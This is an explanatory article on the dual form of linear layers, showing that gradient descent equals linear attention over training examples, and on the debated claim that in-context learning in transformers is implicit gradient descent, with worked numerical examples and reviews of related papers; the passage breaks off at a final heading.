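# The dual form of linear attention and in-context learning as implicit gradient descent

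## What are in-context learning, attention and a gradient step?

In-context learning is a language model's improvement on a task after reading examples of it in its prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, which is puzzling because neural networks ordinarily learn by changing them. One proposed explanation rests on algebra from the 1960s, which *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) restates in modern terms. It concerns a linear layer, the simplest component of a neural network, trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of nudging weights in the direction that lowers the error. The trained layer gives the same output as its initial weights plus a kind of attention over its training examples. Language models also use attention to draw on the examples in their prompts, so *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*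 (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied the result in reverse and argued that a model attending to examples implicitly performs gradient descent. This is disputed for models trained on ordinary text. For instance, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) points to evidence that in-context learning does not always resemble standard learning algorithms.

### Learning from a prompt

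A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a short prompt that makes such a model classify the sentiment of film reviews. The first line pairs the input "Subpar acting." with the sentiment "Negative". The second pairs "Beautiful film." with "Positive". The third contains the input "Amazing." and ends with "Sentiment:". The model's answer is whichever of the two words, "Positive" or "Negative", has the higher probability of coming next. The first two lines are demonstrations, meaning inputs with their answers, and "Amazing." is the test input.

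Fine-tuning would use the same two reviews to change the model's weights. An engineer would measure how badly the model predicts the two labels and adjust the weights so that it predicts them better. The model would then be given "Amazing." without the reviews, and whatever it had learned from them about sentiment would be stored in the new weights. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so the two demonstrations have no effect once they are deleted from the prompt. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls learning that updates parameters by gradients "in-weights learning".

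In-context learning became widely known with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it on a wide range of tasks without updating any weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration added, and 71.2% with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt (typically 10 to 100 in their tests). But more demonstrations do not always help. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's mean accuracy on a 14-way topic classification task fell from 36.0% to 25.9% when the prompt went from no demonstrations to one, because the model often repeated the label of that demonstration.

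"Learning" may also be too strong a word. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. The claim that the model performs gradient descent is about mechanism, so testing it requires examining the model's internal computations.

### Attention, with and without softmax

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which each layer updates. In attention, a token's vector takes in information from other tokens' vectors. Each layer has three matrices, fixed after training, that turn a token's vector into a key, a value and a query vector. To update a token, attention compares its query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token $i$ it has access to. The score for each comparison is the dot product $k_i \cdot q$ (the sum of the products of matching entries), which is large when the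 two vectors point the same way. The scores determine how much of each value $v_i$ goes into the output. The keys and values depend on the text of the prompt, so demonstrations can affect an answer without changing the model's weights.

Nearly all large language models use softmax attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made it the core of the transformer, the architecture that GPT-3 and its successors share. The theory of implicit gradient descent starts from a simpler version, linear attention. The table compares the two. The example underneath uses three tokens with scores 2, 0 and −1, key vectors with $d_k = 4$ entries, and the single numbers 10, 20 and 30 as values.

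| | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $\sum_i \dfrac{\exp(k_i \cdot q/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(k_j \cdot q/\sqrt{d_k})}\, v_i$ | $\sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$ |
| Weights on the three values | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 2, 0, −1 |
| Output in the example | 15.1 | −10 |

Softmax attention has an exponential and a denominator that linear attention lacks. The exponential makes every weight positive, so a token whose key points away from the query vector still contributes a little, whereas linear attention subtracts a multiple of its value. The denominator makes the weights add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values and stays within their range, here 10 to 30. Adding another token takes weight away from all the others. In linear attention, each token's term doesn't depend on the other tokens, and doubling the query vector doubles the output.

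The scaling factor $\sqrt{d_k}$ matters least, since without softmax it would only multiply the whole output by a constant, which the matrices could absorb. Vaswani and colleagues added it because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of $k$ and $q$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With the 64-entry keys of the original transformer, typical scores would be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings typical scores back to around 1.

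"Linear attention" can mean two different things. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) introduced its version as a faster substitute for softmax attention. That version keeps the shared denominator but replaces the exponential with a function $\phi$, which is applied to the key and query vectors before the dot product and chosen so that the scores stay positive. Dai and colleagues use the term for the bare sum in the right-hand column, which has no $\phi$ and no denominator. Irie and colleagues call this unnormalised dot attention. From here on, linear attention means the bare sum, because it matches the algebra of the 1960s exactly.

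### What surrounds attention in a transformer

A transformer is a stack of layers, 96 of them in the largest GPT-3. Each layer first runs attention, usually through several heads at once, where a head is one copy of the operation with its own three matrices. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, using a linear map, a function that sets negative entries to zero, and a second linear map. A residual connection around each of these two parts adds the part's input back to its output, so the layer only needs to compute changes to the vector it receives. Layer normalization rescales the entries of each vector to a standard mean and spread, which keeps the numbers from drifting as they pass through the stack. Vaswani and colleagues applied it after each addition. Theoretical accounts often omit it. For example, the simplified layer in Zhao's monograph on deep learning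 theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), has residual connections but no normalization.

Language models also apply a causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later tokens. Models are trained to predict the next token, and one that could look ahead would copy the answer. In softmax attention, the mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, while in linear attention the sum stops at the current token. In the film reviews, "Beautiful film." can draw on "Subpar acting." and its label, but not the reverse. The test input comes last, so it can draw on both demonstrations.

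### A gradient step on a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and returns $Wx$. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with targets $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the squared-error loss used here is

$$L(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - W x_i \rVert^2 .$$

The residual of example $i$ is its target minus the current prediction, $y_i - Wx_i$. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step.

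For a linear layer, the gradient is an outer product, the matrix made from two vectors by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. The weight in row $r$ and column $c$ of $W$ affects only entry $r$ of the output, in proportion to entry $c$ of the input, so its share of the correction is the error in output entry $r$ times input entry $c$. The outer product of $(3,-1)$ and $(1,2)$, written $(3,-1)\otimes(1,2)$, has the rows $(3,6)$ and $(-1,-2)$. An important property is that applying $a \otimes b$ to a vector $z$ gives $a$ multiplied by the dot product $b \cdot z$. With $z = (1,1)$, the dot product of $(1,2)$ and $z$ is 3, so the result is $(9,-3)$, the same as multiplying out the matrix.

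One gradient step is then

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \otimes x_i, \qquad e_i = \eta\,(y_i - W x_i).$$

The vector $e_i$ is the error signal of example $i$. Irie and colleagues define it for any loss as minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For squared error, this is $\eta$ times the residual. Sources define the loss differently, so their learning rates may not be directly comparable. Zhao's monograph also divides the loss by the number of examples, so with two examples it needs a learning rate of 0.4 to produce the step that 0.2 produces here.

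The formula above is a batch step, which computes every residual from the same starting weights and adds up the corrections. Online gradient descent instead takes one step per example, starting each step from the weights the previous one produced. For squared error this is the delta rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, built a version of it into an attention layer. The two procedures give different results. Suppose a layer has a single weight, starting at 0, with $\eta = 0.5$, and two examples that both have input 1 but targets 1 and 3. The batch step moves the weight to $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$. Online, the first example moves it to 0.5, and the second, whose residual is now 2.5, moves it to 1.75. If the online steps take the examples in the reverse order, the weight ends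 at 1.25.

Unlike a batch step, online descent depends on the order of the examples. Language models are sensitive to order too. Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights four labelled film reviews in every possible order, and for some sets of four, the order alone moved accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. This fits badly with a single batch step on the demonstrations, but it does not show that the model performs online descent, because Zhao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a simpler bias towards answers near the end of the prompt.

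### Two demonstrations and a question

Film reviews are too messy for checking any of this by hand. A regression problem, where the answers are numbers, will do better, and a very small one is enough:

- The first demonstration is $x_1 = (1,0)$ with answer 2.
- The second is $x_2 = (1,1)$ with answer 3.
- The test input is $(1,2)$.

The layer that learns the task has one output, so its weight matrix has a single row, $w$, and its prediction for an input $x$ is the dot product $w \cdot x$. The rule $w = (2,1)$ fits both demonstrations, since $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 = 2$ and $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$, and no other $w$ does. The right answer for the test input is therefore $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 4$. The first entry of every input is 1, so the rule amounts to adding 2 to the second entry.

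Gradient descent starts from the weights $w = (0,0)$ with a learning rate of 0.2, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Before any step, the layer predicts 0 for every input, so the loss on the two demonstrations is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2^2 + 3^2) = 6.5$.

We can now use the demonstrations to answer $(1,2)$ in two ways. In the first, the layer takes a gradient step on the demonstrations and predicts with its updated weights. In the second, a transformer has the demonstrations and the test input in its prompt, and attention produces the prediction without changing any weights. Does reading the two demonstrations amount to a gradient step on them? A match on one test input could be a coincidence, so we should use Irie and colleagues' standard for equivalence, which requires equal outputs on every input.

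## Why does a layer trained by gradient descent equal attention over its training examples?

Gradient descent changes a linear layer only by adding outer products to its weights, each of which contains a training input. When the trained layer multiplies its weights by a new input, it therefore also takes the dot product of that input with each training input, just as attention takes the dot product of a query with each key.

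### The derivation

Take a linear layer with starting weights $W_0$, anywhere in a neural network. Training presents it with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$, for the moment one per step. For each input, backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients from the network's output back to its first layer) produces an error signal $e_t$. Step $t$ adds the outer product of the two:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + e_t \otimes x_t .$$

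The same equation holds for $W_{t-1}$, for $W_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start. Substituting them all gives the final weights:

$$W_T = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \otimes x_t .$$

Now give the trained layer a new input $q$. Applying $e_t \otimes x_t$ to $q$ gives $e_t$ multiplied by the dot product $x_t \cdot q$, so

$$W_T\, q = W_0\, q + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t \cdot q)\, e_t .$$

The sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values, and the new input as the query. The left-hand side is the primal form of the layer, one matrix of fixed size. The right-hand side is the dual form, the initial weights plus attention over all the training examples. The two forms agree for every $q$, so they meet Irie and colleagues' standard for equivalence.

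The derivation holds for any differentiable loss, whatever the other layers are, because the loss and the other layers affect this layer only through $x_t$ and $e_t$. Above the first layer, $x_t$ is the vector that the layer below output at step $t$ for a training image or word. With batches, each example contributes its own pair of vectors, so $T$ is the number of updates times the batch size.

But the error signals can't be known in advance, because each depends on the weights at that step, which depend on all the earlier steps. Computing them requires running the training, so the dual form can rewrite a trained layer but can't replace the training.

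### The example, in both forms

Before training, the residuals of the two demonstrations are simply their answers, 2 and 3, so the error signals are 0.4 and 0.6. One batch step gives

$$w = 0.4\,(1,0) + 0.6\,(1,1) = (1,\ 0.6),$$

and the prediction for the test input (1,2) is $1 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 2 = 2.2$. In the dual form, nobody computes $w$ at all:

| Key (training input) | Value (error signal) | Dot product with (1,2) | Contribution |
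|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (1,1) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Sum | | | 2.2 |

The two forms agree on every input. For an arbitrary input $(a,b)$, the primal form gives $a + 0.6b$, and the dual form gives $0.4a + 0.6(a+b) = a + 0.6b$.

The right answer is 4, so one step covers a bit more than half the distance. It also lowers the loss from 6.5 to 1.48. A second step starts from residuals of 1 and 1.4 and adds two more pairs with the same keys and values of 0.2 and 0.28. Both forms then predict 3.24. The memory now holds four pairs for two distinct examples, because each presentation of an example adds its own pair.

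### An old result

In *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964) studied a procedure that classifies a new point by comparing it with stored ones. They proved that the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine of the 1950s, is a case of this procedure, so their convergence theorems also apply to it. The perceptron is a linear layer with one output and a threshold. It changes its weights only after a mistake, by adding or subtracting the input it misclassified, so its final weights are a signed sum of those inputs. Multiplying a new input by the weights is therefore the same as comparing it with each misclassified input and adding up the signed results.

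When a prediction is a sum of comparisons, replacing the dot product with another measure of similarity gives a kernel machine, which predicts $\sum_i a_i K(x_i, x) + b$. Here $K$ is the kernel, a similarity function that behaves like a dot product between transformed versions of the inputs, and $a_i$ and $b$ are learned. Support vector machines made kernel machines popular in the 1990s, and textbooks have since presented the perceptron in both its primal and dual forms, usually for a layer with a single output.

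Irie and colleagues say that none of their mathematics is new. They wrote the result for whole weight matrices, applied it to layers inside deep networks, described it in terms of keys and values, and ran networks in this form, which they believe nobody had done. Katharopoulos and colleagues, and later Schlag and colleagues, had already used the identity in the other direction, collapsing attention over a long text into a fixed-size matrix to save computation. Collapsing attention over the demonstrations in a prompt in the same way produces the implicit update that the claim about in-context learning depends on.

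### What the dual form implies

One of several consequences that Irie and colleagues draw is that every training pair stays in the memory, so anything the layer has forgotten is still stored but not retrieved. Because the pairs' contributions are added together, later pairs can outweigh earlier ones, which makes the earlier information useless for the prediction. Shuffling the stored pairs does not change the output. Training order matters only because it affected which vectors were stored.

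If a test input is orthogonal to every training input, all the dot products are zero and the layer returns $W_0 x$, as if it had never been trained. If the layer in the example had been trained on only the first demonstration, (1,0), it would predict 0 for the input (0,5), the same as before training. After the second demonstration, no input except zero is orthogonal to both. In general, a layer whose inputs have $d$ entries needs $d$ linearly independent training inputs before no nonzero input is orthogonal to all of them, so exact orthogonality to every training input should be rare after a long training run.

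The decomposition is also not unique. The weights $(1, 0.6)$ can equally be written as attention over the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with values 1 and 0.6, or over the single key $(1, 0.6)$ with value 1. All of these give 2.2 for the test input. The version with training inputs as keys is preferable because only it relates the prediction to the data. Since different attention layers can reproduce the same weight matrix, finding one that does is no evidence of how the matrix came to be.

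The dual form takes more storage than the trained matrix, because it keeps $W_0$, which is just as large, plus an input and an error signal for each of the $T$ presentations. Irie and colleagues estimate that recording the inputs to a single attention layer of the largest GPT-3 over its 300 billion training tokens would take 14 petabytes. They call this huge but not infeasible, and suggest that one could instead train the model twice and compare the test inputs with the training inputs as they come up in the second run.

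### Which optimizers keep the form

Few people train large networks with the plain update above. The identity also holds for other updates, as long as each one is a sum of outer products with training inputs on one side. The learning rate can change during training because the error signal already includes it.

Momentum keeps a running total of past updates, shrinks it by a factor $\beta$ at each step, and adds the total to the weights. The pair from step $t$ therefore enters the weights once at full strength, then again times $\beta$, then times $\beta^2$, and so on. By step $T$ its coefficient is

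$$1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{T-t} = \frac{1-\beta^{\,T-t+1}}{1-\beta}.$$

With the common choice $\beta = 0.9$, nearly all examples end up counting ten times, and the last few count less because their momentum has not yet played out. Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number $\rho$ slightly below 1 before each step, which gives

$$W_T = \rho^{T} W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho^{\,T-t}\, e_t \otimes x_t .$$

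Both change the coefficients but not the keys. The error signals will also differ from those of plain gradient descent, because the weights take another path. With weight decay, the remark that nothing is forgotten no longer holds exactly. At $\rho = 0.999$, a pair from a thousand steps ago counts for 37% of its original strength, and the initial weights fade at the same rate.

Some optimizers multiply the whole gradient by a matrix. FOOF, for example, uses an inverse matrix built from the layer's inputs. If such a matrix $P$ is symmetric, then $(e_t \otimes x_t)P = e_t \otimes (P x_t)$, which is still an outer product. So the layer is still attention over its training examples, with $P x_t$ as the key instead of $x_t$.

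Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, rescales each weight's update separately, unlike gradient descent. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Suppose a layer with one output trains on the single input (1,2), and the output needs to rise. Gradient descent raises the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2. At Adam's first step, the estimated size of each gradient entry equals its actual size, so both weights rise by the learning rate $\eta$. The test input (2,−1) is orthogonal to (1,2), so gradient descent leaves its prediction unchanged, while Adam changes it by $2\eta - \eta = \eta$. Attention over the training inputs can't produce this change, because the test input's dot product with the only training input is zero.

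With Adam, a weaker form of the result holds. A training example's contribution to one entry of the output is still the corresponding entry of its error signal times a comparison of $x_t$ with $q$. But the comparison weights the input entries differently for each output entry, and these weights change during training, so an example no longer has a single attention weight. The exact dual form therefore doesn't describe the training of the many language models that use Adam. The argument about in-context learning doesn't depend on this, because there the "training examples" are the demonstrations and the optimizer is whatever the attention layer computes.

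### Irie and colleagues' experiments

If the dual form is right, we can look up which training examples a network draws on for a given prediction. Irie and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 800 units on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They ran plain stochastic gradient descent for 3,000 steps of 128 images each and recorded every input to each of the three linear layers, which gave 384,000 stored examples per layer. The recorded inputs total about 900 million numbers, around 700 times the network's number of weights. The network classified 97% of the test images correctly.

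They then fed in test images and computed the attention weights, which are the dot products with all 384,000 stored inputs. For an image of a 6, training images of 6s scored high in every layer, but some 0s scored as high or higher, so the individual top matches were a poor guide. Summing the weights over all training examples of each class worked better, and for this image the class 6 had the largest total. The table shows the percentage of test images for which the class with the largest total matched the model's answer, and the percentage for which it matched the true label.

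| Layer | Model right: top class is its answer | Model wrong: top class is its answer | Model wrong: top class is the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 75.1 | 49.5 | 17.2 |
| Middle layer | 78.8 | 52.9 | 18.0 |
| Output layer | 84.7 | 60.1 | 20.6 |

With ten classes, guessing would score around 10%. When the model is wrong, the class with the most total attention matches the model's answer about three times as often as it matches the true label. This is more informative than the matches on correct answers, because a method that merely found similar-looking images might be expected to favour the true label. But in the output layer, the class with the most attention differs from the model's answer for about 15% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so the attention weights leave much of the prediction unexplained.

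Attention weights alone don't show how much each training example contributes to the output, because they leave out the values, which here are the error signals. An example with a high attention weight and a tiny error signal contributes almost nothing, and an error signal can push an answer down as well as up. Irie and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the error signal and found no consistent pattern, presumably because the length discards the signs. They also found no preference for recent training examples.

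The other image experiments added Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. A network trained on both sets together reached 97% accuracy on digits and 87% on clothing. For a picture of an ankle boot, which has label 9, the closest matches in the input layer were other ankle boots. In the output layer, the three closest matches included handwritten digits, one of them a 9. This makes sense if later layers represent the label more than the picture's content.

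Then they trained a network on the digits first and on the clothing afterwards. Accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45%, and accuracy on the clothing reached 85%. The dual form shows concretely how this catastrophic forgetting happens. All the pairs from the digits are still in the memory, but the network classified a test image of a 1 as a 3 because of stored examples of dresses, which are class 3 in the clothing set. Masking out every pair from the second phase would recover the old accuracy on digits, but this only restores the weights as they were after the first phase, which one could also do by saving a copy of them.

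The experiments on text were smaller and only qualitative. Irie and colleagues trained one-layer recurrent networks on about two million words of Wikipedia and on a book of Aesop's fables. For the word "principal" in a test sentence about an ironclad's role in the English Channel, the three closest training passages were all about warships and had the same construction ("Her main battery guns", "Her secondary armament", "Her primary offensive weapon"). A sentence about the singer Nina Simone with a similar structure, "Her first hit song in America", was not among the top matches. In the fables, "as fast as his legs would carry him" retrieved three passages containing "as fast as he could". These examples are suggestive, but Irie and colleagues didn't count how often the matches made sense or test whether removing the retrieved passages would have changed the prediction.

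Irie and colleagues concede most of this. Storage requirements limited them to small datasets. The method cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained unless someone recorded the training or can repeat it exactly. Attention weights show which examples the layer combines, but not how the combination produces a sensible output.

### Better retrieval from the same memory

The failure with the digits and dresses is one of retrieval, and the dot product is a crude way to retrieve. Irie and colleagues suggested replacing it with a stronger function such as softmax. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), including Irie, took up the suggestion in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* and found that changing the function alone doesn't work. The error signals are the right values to store because the retrieval is linear. Under softmax, adding a new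 key changes the denominator abruptly, however small the value stored with it, so adding the pair is no longer equivalent to taking a small step down the loss.

Schlegel and colleagues show that the old rule of storing the input as the key and the error signal as the value still works for kernels without a denominator, such as one that shrinks as two inputs get further apart. For softmax, they give each pair an additional weight that can start near zero, and derive new rules from this. The resulting networks have no fixed weight matrix and grow with each training example. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small colour photographs, they beat ordinary networks trained with plain gradient descent or Adam, but the best ordinary networks, trained with newer optimizers, matched or overtook them. Replacing the feed-forward networks in a small image transformer raised its accuracy on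 CIFAR-10 after one pass through the data from 48.4% to 54.4%. The theory covers momentum and weight decay, but Schlegel and colleagues don't yet know how to extend it to Adam.

### Does a whole network have a dual form?

The identity holds for one linear layer at a time. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a much larger claim, for the entire network at once. Let $y(x)$ be the network's output for input $x$ and $\nabla_w y(x)$ the gradient of that output with respect to all the weights. If the learning rate is vanishingly small, training moves the weights along a smooth path, and the output for $x$ changes at the rate

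$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\; \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i).$$

Each training example changes the prediction in proportion to how similar its gradient is to that of the test input. Domingos calls the sum of these similarities over the path the weights take during training the path kernel, $K$. The trained network is then $\sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b$, where $b$ is the prediction before training. He concluded that the weights of a deep network are a superposition of training examples, and that deep learning may not discover new representations of the data in the way most people believe.

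For a linear layer with one output, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself. This gradient doesn't depend on the weights, so the path kernel reduces to the ordinary dot product, and the equivalence is exact even with large training steps. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the weights change, so the equivalence is only approximate with finite steps.

As Domingos notes, the coefficients $a_i$ in the theorem depend on the test input, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed after training. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found this dependence "difficult to interpret" and preferred to stop the derivation one line earlier, at the sum over training examples and moments in training. They also extended the derivation to steps of finite size, with an error that grows with the sum of the squared learning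 rates. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, objected that practical training steps are too large to follow the smooth path closely. They removed the error by holding the training gradients fixed during each step while averaging the test input's gradient along it. The result is exact but generally gives a separate kernel machine for every training step. These reduce to a single kernel machine if the slope of the loss stays constant during training, which they show is true for classifiers trained with the standard cross-entropy loss when the network's final log-softmax counts as part of the model. They also need the untrained network to give the same output for every input.

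*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the approximate version to training with random batches, momentum and Adam. The extended version holds for the average over random batches, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. As with a single layer, momentum changes how much weight past gradients get, and Adam changes the measure of similarity.

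I think the replies weaken the claim that a deep network is a kernel machine more than they weaken the result behind it. The claim stretches the term "kernel machine", since coefficients that vary with the test input give the formula a lot of freedom. But in all of these papers, the trained network's prediction is its initial prediction plus a sum of contributions from training examples, and gradient similarity determines the size of each contribution.

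### Tracing predictions to training data

Training data attribution, the search for the examples responsible for a given prediction, puts that sum to practical use. A widely used score is TracIn. As *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) defines it, TracIn takes the dot product of a training example's loss gradient with the test example's, multiplies it by the learning rate, and adds up the results over saved copies of the model from different points in training. For a linear layer the gradients are outer products, so for a single token the dot product splits into two factors:

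$$(g_t \otimes x_t) \cdot (g \otimes x) = (g_t \cdot g)\,(x_t \cdot x),$$

where $g_t$ and $g$ are the gradients of the loss at the layer's output. The factor $x_t \cdot x$ is the attention weight from the dual form. The factor $g_t \cdot g$ brings back the error signals that Irie and colleagues' analysis left out, signs included. The price is that one has to specify an answer for the test input, since without an answer it has no loss and no gradient.

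The outer product also reduces storage, and several tools from 2026 exploit this. *Traceprop* (2026) records the two factors for each example during training, when the training loop computes them anyway, whereas earlier tools made one or two additional passes over the training set afterwards. *dattri-LLM* (2026) rewrites the gradients of convolutions, embeddings and normalization layers as sums of outer products too, so one implementation of each attribution method covers them all. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces the loss of safety behaviour in language models back to training documents, compresses each document's gradient to a single outer product per layer. This takes 64 numbers instead of the 1,024 in the full compressed matrix, but it is an approximation because each token in a document has its own outer product.

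These tools have made the recording problem much more manageable than it was for Irie and colleagues in 2022, mostly by compressing what they store. The compression loses the exactness of the dual form, so the tools' scores estimate which examples mattered but don't add up to the layer's output.

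## How does attending to demonstrations become a weight update?

Dai and colleagues applied the dual form in reverse. They started with an attention head that has demonstrations in its prompt and rewrote the demonstrations' contribution as a matrix added to some other weights. The derivation takes only a few lines. Whether it describes learning depends on how closely the resulting matrices resemble weights and gradients.

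### The derivation in reverse

Take one attention head at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. In the film-review prompt, this is the colon after the final "Sentiment". Let the columns of $X'$ be the vectors of the demonstration tokens, and the columns of $X$ the vectors of the test input's own tokens. $[X';X]$ is the two matrices side by side. The head's matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn these vectors into keys and values, and the last token supplies the query vector $q$. The output is

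$$W_V [X';X]\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^{\top} q}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Dai and colleagues remove the softmax and the scaling factor. What remains is linear attention, and its sum splits into a part for the test input and a part for the demonstrations:

$$W_V X (W_K X)^{\top} q \;+\; W_V X' (W_K X')^{\top} q .$$

Dropping the softmax is the only approximation in the derivation, but it is a large one. Under softmax, the two groups of tokens share a denominator, so their contributions don't separate. Dai and colleagues call attention without the softmax a "relaxed" form and list its use among their limitations.

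The rest is naming. The matrix $W_{\text{ZSL}} = W_V X (W_K X)^{\top}$ contains the zero-shot weights, where "zero-shot" means answering without demonstrations. Dai and colleagues chose the name because $W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q$ is the head's output when the prompt consists of the test input alone. The other matrix is the implicit update, a sum with one outer product per demonstration token:

$$\Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_{i} (W_V x'_i) \otimes (W_K x'_i).$$

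The head's output is then $(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$, which has the same shape as the output of a layer trained by gradient descent.

| Trained linear layer | Linear-attention head with demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Initial weights $W_0$ | Zero-shot weights $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ |
| Training inputs $x_t$ | Demonstration keys $W_K x'_i$ |
| Error signals $e_t$ | Demonstration values $W_V x'_i$, the "meta-gradients" |
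| Change made by training | Implicit update $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ |

We can now solve the regression problem with attention. Suppose each demonstration is a single token containing its input and answer, so the two tokens are (1,0,2) and (1,1,3). The test input's token is (1,2,0), with a zero in place of the missing answer. Let $W_K$ and $W_Q$ pick out the first two entries of a token, and let $W_V$ pick out the third and multiply it by 0.2. The demonstrations then have keys (1,0) and (1,1) and values 0.4 and 0.6, so the implicit update is $0.4\,(1,0) + 0.6\,(1,1) = (1,\ 0.6)$. The test token has value 0, so the zero-shot weights are zero. The head outputs 2.2 for the test input, the same value the layer predicted after one gradient step. The two outputs match for every query vector.

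So reading demonstrations can amount to a gradient step on them, but it does here because we chose the matrices to make it so. If $W_V$ multiplied by −0.2 instead, the derivation would still hold, but the implicit update would be (−1, −0.6), which moves the prediction away from the right answer.

### The model as a meta-optimizer

Dai and colleagues read the derivation as an account of in-context learning in three steps:

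1. The pretrained model acts as a "meta-optimizer", an optimizer that is itself the product of training.
2. As the model processes the demonstrations, it produces meta-gradients, the demonstration values.
3. Attention applies the meta-gradients to the original model, and the result is a model adapted to the task.

Ordinary training needs a backward pass to get its gradients. Here the forward pass does all the work.

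To support the claim that this is implicit fine-tuning, they needed a kind of fine-tuning to compare it with. Demonstrations act on a head by adding keys and values, so they restricted fine-tuning to the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. It uses the same demonstrations in the same template, takes one step per demonstration in prompt order, and trains on the usual objective of predicting the next token. They then list four properties that the two procedures share:

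- Both perform gradient descent, in the sense that both add a matrix to the zero-shot weights.
- Both get their information from the same examples.
- Both have the same causal order: no demonstration can affect how the model processed an earlier one.
- Both act only on attention keys and values.

I don't think this list is strong evidence that in-context learning works like fine-tuning. The last two properties hold because Dai and colleagues designed the fine-tuning that way. Any procedure that uses the demonstrations would share the same examples with fine-tuning, including one that copies the label of the most similar review. The remaining property is gradient descent, and the evidence for it is that both outputs have the form $(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W)\,q$. But any change to a linear head can be written in this form, because the difference between two matrices is a matrix.

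The two added matrices also work differently, which is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only $W_V$. By the dual form, training adds $\sum_i e_i \otimes x'_i$ to $W_V$, with one term per training token. If $k_j$ is the key of the test input's $j$-th token $x_j$, and $k'_i$ and $v'_i$ are the key and value of demonstration token $i$, the change in the head's output is

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j}\sum_{i} (k_j \cdot q)\,(x'_i \cdot x_j)\; e_i}_{\text{fine-tuning } W_V} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_i (k'_i \cdot q)\; v'_i}_{\text{demonstrations in the prompt}} .$$

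With demonstrations in the prompt, the head compares the query vector directly with each demonstration token. After fine-tuning, a demonstration token affects the output only if it resembles some token of the test input, and only as much as the query vector attends to that token. The matrix that fine-tuning adds to the zero-shot weights therefore changes with each test input, while the implicit update stays the same because the causal mask keeps the demonstrations' keys and values independent of whatever follows them. The two could still push a model's predictions in similar directions, and Dai and colleagues measured whether they do in two GPT models.

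### What is exact and what is analogy

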